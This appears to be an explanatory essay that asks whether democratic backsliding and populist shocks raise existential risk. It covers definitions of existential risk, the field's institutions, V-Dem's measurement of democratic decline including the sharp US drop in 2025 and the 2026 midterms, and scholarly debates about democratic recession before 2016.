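# Democratic backsliding and populist shocks as an existential risk factor

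## What existential-risk research is, and the charge against it

Existential-risk research is the study of how humanity could die out or permanently lose its future in some other way. It became a field in the early 2000s, first at Oxford, and its researchers have worked on nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. They worried about politics too, though mainly about a permanent world dictatorship. Critics think they were looking too far ahead and paid too little attention to the weakening of existing democracies, Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, and Donald Trump's election in the United States a few months later. The critics add that researchers then drew up plans for governing AI as if states would stay stable, competent and lawful.

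### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out both notions in 2002 and refined them in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may die out early. It may survive but permanently stagnate before reaching technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. It may reach maturity in a form so bad, and so hard to repair, that most of the potential value is lost. Or it may reach maturity in a good form and later ruin its prospects.

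An existential catastrophe can leave billions of people alive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a nuclear war or a pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. By the same reasoning, the chance that extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support is an existential risk, even if it does not bring extinction any closer. Greaves also lists an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Researchers call this stable totalitarianism, and it is a common example. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety researchers, includes permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction in its opening definition.

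These definitions depend mainly on permanence, which is hard to establish in politics. Greaves imagines a regime that seizes the whole world with the help of AI and looks likely to last forever. An observer shortly afterwards would want to call that an existential catastrophe. But if the term means that humanity actually loses a large fraction of its future value, the observer cannot be certain, since the regime might still fall. One solution is to define the catastrophe by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A takeover that will very probably last then counts immediately, because it has already removed most of the expected value of humanity's future. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed a definition of this kind in 2015, partly because Bostrom's wording was hard to apply to a world totalitarian state that oppresses people for a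 time and then collapses, according to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field by two of its researchers.

A government taking over the courts in a single country falls far short of an existential catastrophe. Voters or rivals may remove that government, and the rest of the world carries on meanwhile. If such an event belongs in the study of existential risk at all, it is usually as an existential risk factor, a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without having to be one itself.

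The line is drawn so high partly because of the number of future lives at stake. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw a greater one between the two wars, because only the second ends a history that might last another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if at least a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, that comes to about 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth a hundred million (10^8) lives in expectation.

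The calculation depends on counting people who may never exist equally with people alive now, which many philosophers refuse to do. For anyone who accepts it, even a terrible period of misgovernment matters mainly for how it changes the odds of extinction or permanent ruin. Bostrom described the worst wars and epidemics so far as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", a remark from which Beard and Torres took their title.

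A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, from which humanity may well recover. There is no agreed threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), as quoted by Gizmodo, puts it at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact. The Black Death would qualify, since it may have killed closer to one in six of the people then alive, according to a HuffPost article on the same report. The 1918 influenza killed up to one in twenty, so it would fall short on deaths alone, although almost everyone would call it a catastrophe.

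Others define the term differently. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has published a definition that covers any risk bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. A lasting political decline could perhaps qualify directly under that wording. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, in provisions that Congress passed in 2022, uses the term more narrowly, for human extinction alone. It defines "global catastrophic risk" vaguely, as the risk of events that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back at the global scale. Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies, and do not include a breakdown of government.

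In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that choosing a definition also means choosing values. They point out that under Bostrom's original scheme, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years, but without major technological progress, would have suffered an existential catastrophe. They suspect most people would not consider that future as bad as extinction in a nuclear war. They would rather study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which human futures are best. The field still usually uses the broader definition, which refers to "potential" and is what lets political outcomes count as existential catastrophes.

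### Who does the research, and who pays

The field is small, and the same people appear throughout it. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its staff included philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. The institute says it helped start the study of existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI governance, and its list of key papers includes Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its former members have continued the work at Oxford and elsewhere.

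The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, founded in 2012, draws on a range of disciplines, including ecology and disaster law. The risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, in 2011. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit, advises people on which careers do the most good and has steered many towards work on existential risk. Coefficient Giving is the field's main funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

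Effective altruism, more than any shared method, connects these organisations. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to choose where money and careers do the most good, and it began with global poverty. Toby Ord, then at Oxford, co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and for some years the typical recommendation was to fight tropical diseases such as malaria. Some members then reasoned that if everyone's welfare counts equally, and if most of the people who will ever live are not yet born, the largest gains must lie in the future. This reasoning is the core of longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermism leads readily to concern about existential risk, because extinction would remove that future altogether.

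The existential-risk and effective altruism communities overlap heavily but are not identical. Beard and Torres, whose history runs to 2020, judge that a large portion of the field's scholars, maybe a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. Effective altruism brought the field people, money, and a way of ranking problems by how important, tractable, and neglected they are. A problem that already has plenty of people and money ranks lower, since another researcher or dollar is likely to add less. Beard and Torres use these criteria to explain why so many longtermists settled on AI safety, where they thought their resources would achieve the most, whether or not they considered AI the most likely cause of a global catastrophe.

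None of this excluded politics in principle. Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis gave longtermism its fullest early statement, distinguished "targeted" work against particular dangers from "broad" efforts to improve civilisation's course, among which he listed better political systems, education and science. Some researchers had also come to dislike studying one dramatic hazard at a time. Beard and Torres describe a more recent strand of work, strong at Cambridge, on what makes societies vulnerable and how failures spread from one system to another. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher whom they place in this strand, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly and fit neatly into one discipline, to "unsexy" ones, such as topsoil erosion and fiscal unsustainability, which build up slowly and belong to no single discipline. A slow decline in democratic institutions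 seems to fit the second description too.

The field's funding and geography have also drawn criticism. Cremer and Kemp note that institutions working on existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, that wealthy donors often hold advisory positions, and that most of the researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They conclude that a narrow and powerful group has too much say over questions that concern everyone, and they want more democratic ways of judging the field's proposals. This complaint is about how the field governs itself, and accepting or rejecting it does not settle whether the researchers have judged the state of the world's democracies correctly.

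### Two kinds of democracy

The word "democracy" can mean electoral democracy or liberal democracy, and a country can have the first without the second. In an electoral democracy, citizens choose their rulers in free and fair multiparty elections. A liberal democracy is an electoral democracy in which courts, the legislature and individual rights also constrain the executive between elections.

Poland was a backsliding democracy, not an autocracy, for most of the period from 2015 to 2023. The Law and Justice party won the 2015 parliamentary election, filled the Constitutional Tribunal with judges it chose, and then gave parliament the power to pick most members of the council that nominates judges. This gave the government partial control over courts that might have stopped it. Yet opposition parties kept competing and winning seats. In October 2023 they won a majority, even though state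 television openly favoured the government, and Law and Justice left office.

A country can thus become much less liberal while its elections still decide who governs. For this reason V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates political regimes every year, scores how liberal a country is separately from how democratic its elections are. The distinction also affects what a warning about "the decline of democracy" means. An observer who counts only changes of government through elections may see little wrong in a country where a lawyer watching the courts sees many problems.

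### The four claims in the charge

People often complain that effective altruists neglect politics. *Criticism of EA and longtermism*, an essay on the movement's online forum, argues that addressing nearly every long-term danger of the next hundred years requires better governments and institutions, and that the movement has overlooked this because it is sceptical of institutions. The charge about democratic decline is more specific and consists of four claims. A person could reasonably accept some and reject others.

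The critics claim that democracies were declining and that this could have been known at the time. Evidence from the 2020s may show that a decline had begun much earlier, but it cannot by itself show that anyone was at fault for missing it. For that, the critics need warnings or data that a careful reader could have found at the time, ideally before the votes of 2016. They also need to say what was declining, since a loss of judicial independence and a loss of free elections show up in different evidence and need not happen together.

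For democratic decline to raise existential risk, weaker democratic institutions must make extinction or permanent ruin more likely, perhaps through the way governments handle nuclear weapons, epidemics or new technology. It is not enough for decline to be bad, or even to kill many people. The size of the effect also matters, because almost any large social change will shift the probability of a distant catastrophe by some amount.

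The charge is that the existential-risk field gave this decline less weight than the evidence warranted. Judging it requires comparing what researchers wrote and funded with what they had reason to believe. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), did cover totalitarianism and social collapse alongside asteroids and nuclear war. But a chapter on established totalitarian states may contain little about democracies whose elected governments are dismantling the checks on their power. Researchers can also appeal to the test of neglectedness, since they may have thought the decline serious but left it to the many political scientists, journalists and campaigners already working on it.

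Critics say that plans for frontier AI governance (the rules and institutions for the most capable AI systems and their developers) assume governments that can carry out their decisions, keep to them after an election, and use their powers within the law. They also say that the plans inherited this assumption from the field's inattention to democratic decline. The first claim can be checked by reading each plan. The second may be wrong even where the first is right, because planners may have described what a well-run state ought to do without predicting that any state will be well run, or may have considered badly run states and found nothing useful to propose for them.

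## What democratic backsliding is and how it is measured

Whether democracies were declining before 2016, or are now, depends on what counts as decline and who measures it. The standard definition is broad enough to cover both a military coup and a new law on appointing judges. The best-known measurements rely largely on expert judgement, and some political scientists suspect that the experts have just become more pessimistic.

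### Bermeo's six forms

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, defined backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy. She described six main forms and argued that slower forms that look lawful were replacing the blatant ones.

Three forms of democratic backsliding had become rarer by the time Bermeo wrote: classic coups, executive coups and open fraud on election day. In a classic coup, officers or other members of the state elite illegally remove the head of government and set no date for giving power back. In an executive coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five executive coups in the 1990s, but between 2000 and 2013 Niger was the only democracy to have one.

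Other forms of backsliding persisted or became more common. In a promissory coup, the leaders claim to be rescuing democracy and promise early elections. Promissory coups made up 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterwards, but the promised elections were often delayed. Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji each waited more than six years for a vote. In strategic election manipulation, a government gives itself an advantage long before polling day, for example by keeping rivals off the ballot or filling the electoral commission with its supporters, so that the election itself does not look fraudulent.

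Executive aggrandizement, the sixth form, is what people usually mean by backsliding today. An elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, through legal channels. Bermeo's main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts. Because elected officials with a strong popular mandate made all these changes, it is hard to say when backsliding began or to rally people against any single step.

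### Coups, bad policy and weak states

Bermeo counts coups as backsliding, but many later scholars use the term only for elected governments weakening their own democracies. The criticism of existential-risk researchers is mostly about backsliding in this narrower sense.

Bad policy is different from democratic backsliding. A government that starts a ruinous war or mishandles an epidemic has left democracy intact if courts can still rule against it, journalists can still report on it and voters can still remove it. The line is sometimes hard to draw, because healthy democracies frequently change their election and media laws, and Bermeo admits that it is often difficult to prove that a particular change has a bad purpose. A violent crisis is not necessarily backsliding either. USAID's *Theories of Democratic Change Phase 1* (2022) includes a case study on distinguishing the two in Kenya in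 2007, when a disputed presidential election led to widespread killing.

State capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides, can also vary independently of democracy. A country may hold fair elections but be unable to collect its taxes, while China's government is highly capable but allows no competitive national elections. But measures of the two partly overlap. V-Dem, the Gothenburg institute, includes an indicator of whether the state administration is impartial and follows rules. A president who replaces experienced officials with loyalists could lower both the country's democracy score and its capacity.

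V-Dem prefers the term autocratization, which means any substantial move towards autocracy, from whatever starting point. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey, counts 44 autocratizing countries (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). That number includes dictatorships that are becoming harsher, so fewer than 44 democracies are backsliding. But V-Dem (2026) treated autocratization and backsliding as synonyms when it announced the report.

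### How V-Dem turns expert answers into a score

V-Dem begins by surveying experts every year. Scholars who have worked on German elections and parties, for instance, answer questions about them. Five or more experts typically rate each indicator for each country, so that no one person's opinion decides the result.

Two experts who agree about the facts may still give different answers because one is stricter. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model instead of simply averaging the answers. The model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is, partly from experts' ratings of the same invented countries. It then produces a best estimate of the country's real level on that indicator, with a range of uncertainty.

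Next, V-Dem combines related indicators into components such as clean elections, freedom of expression and legislative constraints on the executive. The components go into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index (E) covers elections, the right to vote, and the freedoms of speech and association that make elections meaningful. A separate liberal component (C) covers courts, the legislature and individual rights. The Liberal Democracy Index (L) combines the two:

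L = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E^1.585 × C

The last term multiplies the two scores, so each adds less to the total when the other is low. Independent courts, for example, add less where elections are a sham. The exponent lowers middling electoral scores, turning 0.5 into about 0.33.

### The fall in the United States' score

In V-Dem's 2026 release, the United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 for 2025. The country now ranks 51st of 179, down from 20th. V-Dem gives a 68% interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score, meaning it estimates about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies in that range. Even the top of the range is well below the best estimate for 2024.

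Falls of this size are rare. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly observations of countries since 1789 in the data show a larger one-year drop. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founder, said in an interview quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) that Donald Trump had suppressed democratic institutions as much in one year as Viktor Orbán had in Hungary in about four and Erdoğan had in Turkey in about ten.

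The electoral index fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74. Given both years' figures, the formula implies that the liberal component fell from about 0.89 to about 0.74. The overall score would have been about 0.66 if only the liberal component had fallen, and it would have been about 0.65 if only the electoral index had fallen. Each therefore accounts for roughly half of the drop in the overall score.

The electoral index can fall in a year without a national election because it includes freedom of expression and the media, where V-Dem recorded some of the largest declines. The experts rate elections themselves only in election years, so in 2025 the indicators for fraud and fairness still described the 2024 vote. V-Dem notes that this limited how far the index could fall that year. Lindberg called the November 2026 midterm elections a critical test.

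### How the 2026 midterms went

The Trump administration tried to change how states ran the vote. Trump issued executive orders to impose nationwide rules on mail ballots, voter identification and proof of citizenship, and the Justice Department sued states across the country to obtain their voter rolls. Federal courts blocked all of these efforts, according to the L.A. Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms ‘free and fair’* (2026).

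The US government also declined to invite election observers from the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), which had observed twelve federal elections since 2002, according to Swissinfo's *What's behind the US decision not to invite OSCE election observers* (2026). The OSCE said this broke commitments its members made in Copenhagen in 1990, ZDFheute's *Wahlen in den USA* (2026) reported. The White House replied that American citizens should observe American elections. Without the OSCE's outside assessment, which most news organisations treat as authoritative, the main evidence comes from domestic observers, officials and polls.

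The evidence from the 2026 US midterms is mostly reassuring. Voting on 3 November passed without widespread disruption, according to NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026). The Justice Department had announced monitors for every state, and New Mexico officials complained that some monitors were questioning voters. The feared immigration raids near polling places did not happen. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Trump said that evening that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, though he later claimed, without evidence, that Democrats had cheated.

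The counting also went smoothly in states where it might not have. No Arizona county tried to avoid certifying the results, although some had in 2020 and 2022 (KJZZ, *Arizona's leaders certify midterm results. Counties don't claim fraud*, 2026). In Utah, several Republicans asked for a delay so that officials could investigate voting hardware and ballot paper. Lieutenant Governor Deidre Henderson found no merit in the request, and the state board certified the results unanimously (KSL, *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*).

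Pew Research Center's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026) found that 83% of voters thought the elections had been run well across the country, including 97% of those who backed Democratic House candidates and 63% of those who backed Republicans. In a University of California, San Diego poll of all adults, two-thirds agreed that the elections were "free and fair". That share rose from 55% before the vote to 93% after it among Democrats, and fell from 55% to 46% among Republicans. People tend to trust an election more when their side wins, so these figures are weak evidence of how well officials ran it.

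Political scientists disagree about how much danger the 2026 US midterms were in. Frances Lee had predicted an ordinary midterm, and told John Sides in *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (2026) that her optimism had been too cautious. Turnout was the second highest for a midterm in over a century, and new district maps did not save the ruling party. *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) includes interviews with scholars who thought the danger had been real. Steven Levitsky of Harvard listed the administration's attempts to tilt the contest and credited lawyers, courts and an alert opposition with stopping them. A month earlier, he and his co-author Lucan Way had written that the country had already become a competitive authoritarian regime, in which elections are real but unfair. McFaul noted their claim in *Democracy in America Bent but Did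 Not Break*, while celebrating the result.

The size of the Democrats' victory made the election an easier test for the officials who count and certify votes. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reports that Democrats won the House vote by 56% to 42%, the widest margin for either party in that period. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Langfitt that such a clear result was hard to deny. Officials would have faced much more pressure if a Senate majority had depended on a few thousand mail ballots.

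V-Dem's next scores will include ratings of this election. They could well confirm that American elections remain sound, but that would not reverse the decline V-Dem recorded in 2025, which was mostly in the powers of Congress, the rule of law and freedom of expression.

### Why averages disagree

V-Dem has published two accurate statements about democracy worldwide that differ mainly because one gives more weight to countries with more people. Nord and colleagues, who use that weighting, report that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. The steering committee that released the data says that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015.

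Suppose ten countries all score 0.5 for democracy. One has 550 million people and the other nine have 50 million each. Ten years later the large country has fallen to 0.3 and the other nine have not changed. The average score across countries is now (0.3 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.48, a fall of 4%. Weighted by population, the average is 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.39, a fall of 22%.

India does much of this work in the real figures. The two statements differ in other ways too. The steering committee compared scores on the electoral index, while Nord and colleagues used the liberal one. The population-weighted average also peaked in 2003, so a good part of its fall came before 2015. It can even fall when no country changes at all, if population grows faster in autocracies. Nord and colleagues calculate four averages of the Liberal Democracy Index:

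| Average weighted by | Peak | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each country counts equally) | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| Territory | not given | not given | Same as 1989 |
| Economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

They prefer the population-weighted figure because democracy is rule by the people, and in their view progress in the Seychelles does not make up for decline in India. But a political scientist studying how often democracy fails has good reason to count countries equally. The last row may matter most for existential risk, since rich and powerful states have more influence over nuclear weapons and advanced technology. That average has also fallen furthest, and the United States caused its sharp drop in 2025.

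Counts of democracies are also uncertain because some countries lie close to the dividing line. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies, down from 95 in 2016, but they put the possible range for 2025 at 74 to 95.

### Whether the experts are biased

Other ratings offer only a partial check on V-Dem. Freedom House, an American non-profit, has analysts score countries out of 100 on political rights and civil liberties. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index also includes political participation and political culture, so a country can gain points for higher turnout even while its courts weaken. Both ratings rely heavily on judgement, so their agreement with V-Dem is weaker confirmation than it looks.

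Bright Line Watch, a project that surveys American political scientists, reports their average rating of American democracy as 67 out of 100 in November 2024, 53 in April 2025 and 60 in July 2026 (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). This supports V-Dem's finding of a sharp fall in 2025 and suggests a partial recovery before the midterms. The ratings can also respond to events outside domestic politics. *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), also from Bright Line Watch, reports that the experts rated American democracy lower after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. They may have been judging the president's freedom to use force unchecked, or may simply have disliked the operation.

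In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2023), Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined indicators that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade, although expert ratings showed one. They considered two explanations for the difference. Experts may have become harsher, marking governments down for conduct they would once have let pass, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that experts can detect but these indicators miss. Little and Meng did not rule out the second explanation, but thought the existing evidence did not establish it.

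If experts have become stricter, V-Dem's statistical model might not detect the change. The model can correct for differences in strictness between experts, but it is much harder to correct for all of them becoming stricter together.

Carl Henrik Knutsen, Kyle Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of democracy and also involve judgement. They tested whether growing pessimism among experts had produced the decline in their data, and reported little evidence that it had.

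Bermeo's account gives some reason to expect the gap that Little and Meng found, since a leader who practises strategic manipulation tries to avoid anything an observer could easily count. Hungary shows the trouble with relying on election results alone. V-Dem classed it in 2025 as an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds multiparty elections without meeting democratic standards, and voters removed its government in 2026. The defeat shows that the elections mattered, but they may still have been unfair, because an unpopular government can lose even with the state's help.

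Expert bias could plausibly explain part of a slow drift, such as the 10% fall in the average country's score since 2012, but it explains the American result less well. V-Dem found that most countries' scores barely moved in 2025, whereas growing pessimism among experts everywhere would probably have lowered them. Experts on the United States could still have a bias of their own, especially as many of them work at universities that the administration has attacked. But that bias would have to be very large to explain a fall three times the size of any other country's that year.

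### How often backsliding ends in breakdown

A drop in a country's democracy score matters much less for the long-term future if the country soon recovers. *How Democracies Prevail*, by the V-Dem researchers Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), found that democracies that begin to autocratize avoid breakdown only about one time in five. It counted 59 such episodes since 1993, and 36 democracies that had broken down. More reassuringly, a later study by V-Dem researchers, *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), found that 52% of all autocratization episodes since 1900 became U-turns, in which democratization closely followed. Over the last 30 years the share was 73%.

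These findings are compatible because a breakdown and a U-turn can happen in the same country. If an elected president turns a democracy into an autocracy and protesters force free elections five years later, the first study counts a breakdown and the second counts a U-turn. The second also includes countries that were autocracies from the start, became harsher, and then returned to roughly where they had been.

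Both studies also leave out small declines, because they count an episode only if a country's score has fallen substantially. A government that tried to take over the courts and lost the next election might never appear in the data. Including such failed attempts would make democracies look more resilient, but researchers would have to decide which attempts were serious.

Wealth and age seem to protect democracies. *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023) uses historical data to estimate that the risk of breakdown is extremely low for a country like the United States. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) similarly argues that backsliding in rich democracies rarely goes as far as breakdown. But both papers predate 2025, and very few countries have had a one-year fall like the American one. The low historical rate for rich democracies is less reassuring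 about the United States now that it has lost a quarter of its score.

The opposition's actions may also matter. In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk (2022) examine how opposition parties' strategies affect whether an aggrandizing leader brings democracy down. Bermeo thought that oppositions could win power back as long as some electoral competition survived, and she found that countries whose democracies had collapsed were returning to democracy sooner than in the past. Nord and colleagues now class 18 countries as democratizing, ten of which are making U-turns, but they cite Zambia, an earlier U-turn, as an example of how fragile such recoveries can be.

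## What political scientists warned of before 2016

By the time Britain voted to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016, political scientists had been warning about the state of democracy for almost twenty years. Most warnings concerned countries that had only recently begun to hold free elections. Very few scholars thought rich, long-established democracies were in danger, and some doubted that there was any general decline.

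### Elected leaders who ignored limits on their power

In *The Rise of Illiberal Democracy* (1997), the journalist Fareed Zakaria argued that elections were spreading faster than the rule of law. Voters in many new democracies had chosen leaders who then disregarded constitutional limits. Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, had issued close to 300 decrees in eight years, about three times as many as all his predecessors combined. In Russia, Boris Yeltsin had used force against parliament, suspended the constitutional court and fired provincial governors. Zakaria thought Yeltsin might well be a liberal democrat at heart, but worried about the powerful presidency he had created and hoped that his successor, who turned out to be Vladimir Putin, would not abuse it.

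Zakaria's figures came from Freedom House, which then rated political liberties and civil liberties separately, each from 1 (best) to 7. He took the countries whose two ratings added up to between 5 and 10, which put them between dictatorship and secure democracy. Within this group, he classed countries as illiberal democracies if they did better on political liberties than on civil ones. Their share of the group had risen from 22% to 50% in seven years.

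The illiberal share could have risen without anyone losing freedoms. A dictatorship that holds its first real election but keeps its censors joins the illiberal group, though nobody there has lost any rights. When a country becomes fully liberal, it leaves the middle group, which also raises the illiberal share of the countries that remain. Zakaria had good evidence that a country could have elections without liberty, but much weaker evidence that liberty was declining.

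Zakaria was more accurate about how democracies would weaken than about where. He expected the problems of government in the 21st century to arise within democracies and to be hard to address because the leaders responsible would have a popular mandate. Bermeo described executive aggrandizement in much the same way in 2016. But Zakaria treated the West as the model, and he counted Poland and Hungary among the successes, partly because much of Central Europe had inherited the legal traditions of the Austro-Hungarian empire. Both countries later became the European Union's best-known cases of backsliding.

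### The democratic recession

Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Democratic Rollback* (2008) that the world had slipped into a "democratic recession", and he blamed corrupt and predatory government. More countries had lost freedom than gained it for two years running, which had not happened since 1994, according to a summary in *What makes democracy work?* (2008) by CIPE, an American organisation that promotes private enterprise and democracy. Diamond said that established democracies were under threat as well as new ones, but CIPE's examples were Nigeria, Russia and Venezuela.

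Freedom House repeated the warning every year. Its reports described a "pushback" against democracy in 2006, an accelerating erosion in 2009 and an "authoritarian resurgence" in 2013. By its 2016 report, it had recorded ten consecutive years of decline, as Waldner and Lust (2018) note in *Unwelcome Change*.

Freedom House's count of gains and losses measures how many countries moved in each direction, but not how far. The world's average rating, on the same scale from 1 to 7, improved from 4.38 in 1974 to 3.22 in 2005. It then slipped to about 3.30 over ten years of bad headlines, losing roughly 7% of the improvement since 1974.

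Diamond made his fullest case in *Facing Up to the Democratic Recession* (2015), where he called the recession "mild but protracted". His main evidence was the 25 breakdowns he counted between 2000 and 2014, cases in which a democracy stopped meeting minimal standards for free and fair elections. The share of democracies that broke down fell from 16% in 1974–1983 to 8% in 1984–1993, then rose to 11% in 1994–2003 and 14% in 2004–2013. Adding the three breakdowns of 2014 would bring the latest figure to 16%.

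Thirteen of the 25 breakdowns came from elected rulers abusing their power, and only eight from military intervention. Diamond admitted that the slow breakdowns were hard to date. He put the end of Russian democracy in 2000, for instance, while Freedom House put it in 2005.

He also looked at 27 large or strategically important countries outside the established West. Twelve had worse freedom ratings at the end of 2013 than at the end of 2005, and he judged that three more had deteriorated. Only Singapore and Pakistan had improved, both modestly. This was better evidence of a recession than an average that counts every country equally.

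### The case against a recession

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way replied in the same issue of the Journal of Democracy with *The Myth of Democratic Recession* (2015). They compared four democracy indices, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and found that none had a lower average in 2013 than at the start of its series in the 2000s. Since the mid-2000s, when the recession had supposedly started, only Freedom House's average had fallen, from 0.63 to 0.62. Between 2005 and 2013, ten countries improved substantially on Freedom House's ratings and eight deteriorated.

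Levitsky and Way explained the gloom by arguing that observers had misread the 1990s. After the Cold War, many dictators lost their foreign backers and could not pay their soldiers, so they tolerated elections they could not prevent. Cambodia's government let the United Nations run a competitive election in 1993, when the state had nearly collapsed. Once its finances recovered and foreign pressure eased, it went back to repressing its rivals. Levitsky and Way argued that this was not a democratic failure, because Cambodia had never been a democracy. They also objected to treating a lack of progress as decline, as when Freedom House's Arch Puddington expressed disappointment that China had not enacted democratic reforms in the year it hosted the Olympics.

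They then proposed counting a regime as a democracy only if at least one elected government had held free elections and peacefully handed power to an elected successor. In 16 of Diamond's 25 breakdowns, the regime failed this test. Of the other nine, only five still had authoritarian governments in 2014.

The test excludes any democracy that collapses before its first handover of power, so it is stricter than it may seem. New democracies are the most fragile, and leaving out the ones that fail early makes the rest look more stable. Diamond's looser standard has the opposite fault, since it includes countries where a single decent election had changed very little. The two sides mostly agreed about what had happened but disagreed about which countries had been democracies to begin with. Plattner (2015), one of the journal's editors, thought that the clearest decline was in democracy's reputation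 and that the evidence about countries themselves could support either side.

Neither side was worried about Poland. Diamond listed it among the newer democracies that were firmly established, and Levitsky and Way praised its institutions for restraining President Lech Kaczyński. Poland's backsliding began later in 2015, after his party, Law and Justice, won the election.

### Whether rich democracies were safe

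Political scientists had good reason to think that rich democracies were secure. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi had found that no consolidated democracy with an income per person above $6,000 in 1985 prices, or about $18,000 today, had ever collapsed. Democracy had also survived earlier alarms. In 1975 the Trilateral Commission, a group of experts from rich democracies, feared that voters were demanding more than governments could afford. Galston (2017) recalls that these doubts helped bring about the conservative governments of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, and both countries remained democracies.

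Diamond called the loss of energy and self-confidence in Western democracy perhaps the most worrying part of the democratic recession. He cited the 2013 shutdown of the US federal government and the public's low opinion of Congress. But he worried mainly that a badly functioning United States would set a poor example and stop promoting democracy abroad. He did not suggest that American democracy might break down.

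Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk raised that possibility in a September 2015 New York Times essay, *Across the Globe, a Growing Disillusionment With Democracy*. They granted that no rich and long-established democracy had ever collapsed, but thought public support for democracy was weakening in such countries. They later recalled that their argument had seemed out of step with the times, when the moderates David Cameron and Barack Obama were in office.

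Their academic article, *The Democratic Disconnect* (2016), appeared in the July 2016 issue of the Journal of Democracy, after the British referendum. The essay had already reported how many Americans thought it essential to live in a democracy and how many favoured army rule, so an attentive reader could have known those figures nine months before the vote. The article added that more young Americans were calling democracy a bad system. All the figures came from the World Values Survey, which polls people in almost a hundred countries:

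- Asked how essential it was to live in a democracy, 72% of Americans born before the Second World War chose 10 out of 10. Only about 30% of those born since 1980 did.
- In 2011, 24% of Americans in their late teens or early twenties called democracy a bad or very bad way to run the country, up from 16% of that age group in 1995.
- The share of Americans who thought army rule would be good rose from one in sixteen in 1995 to one in six.

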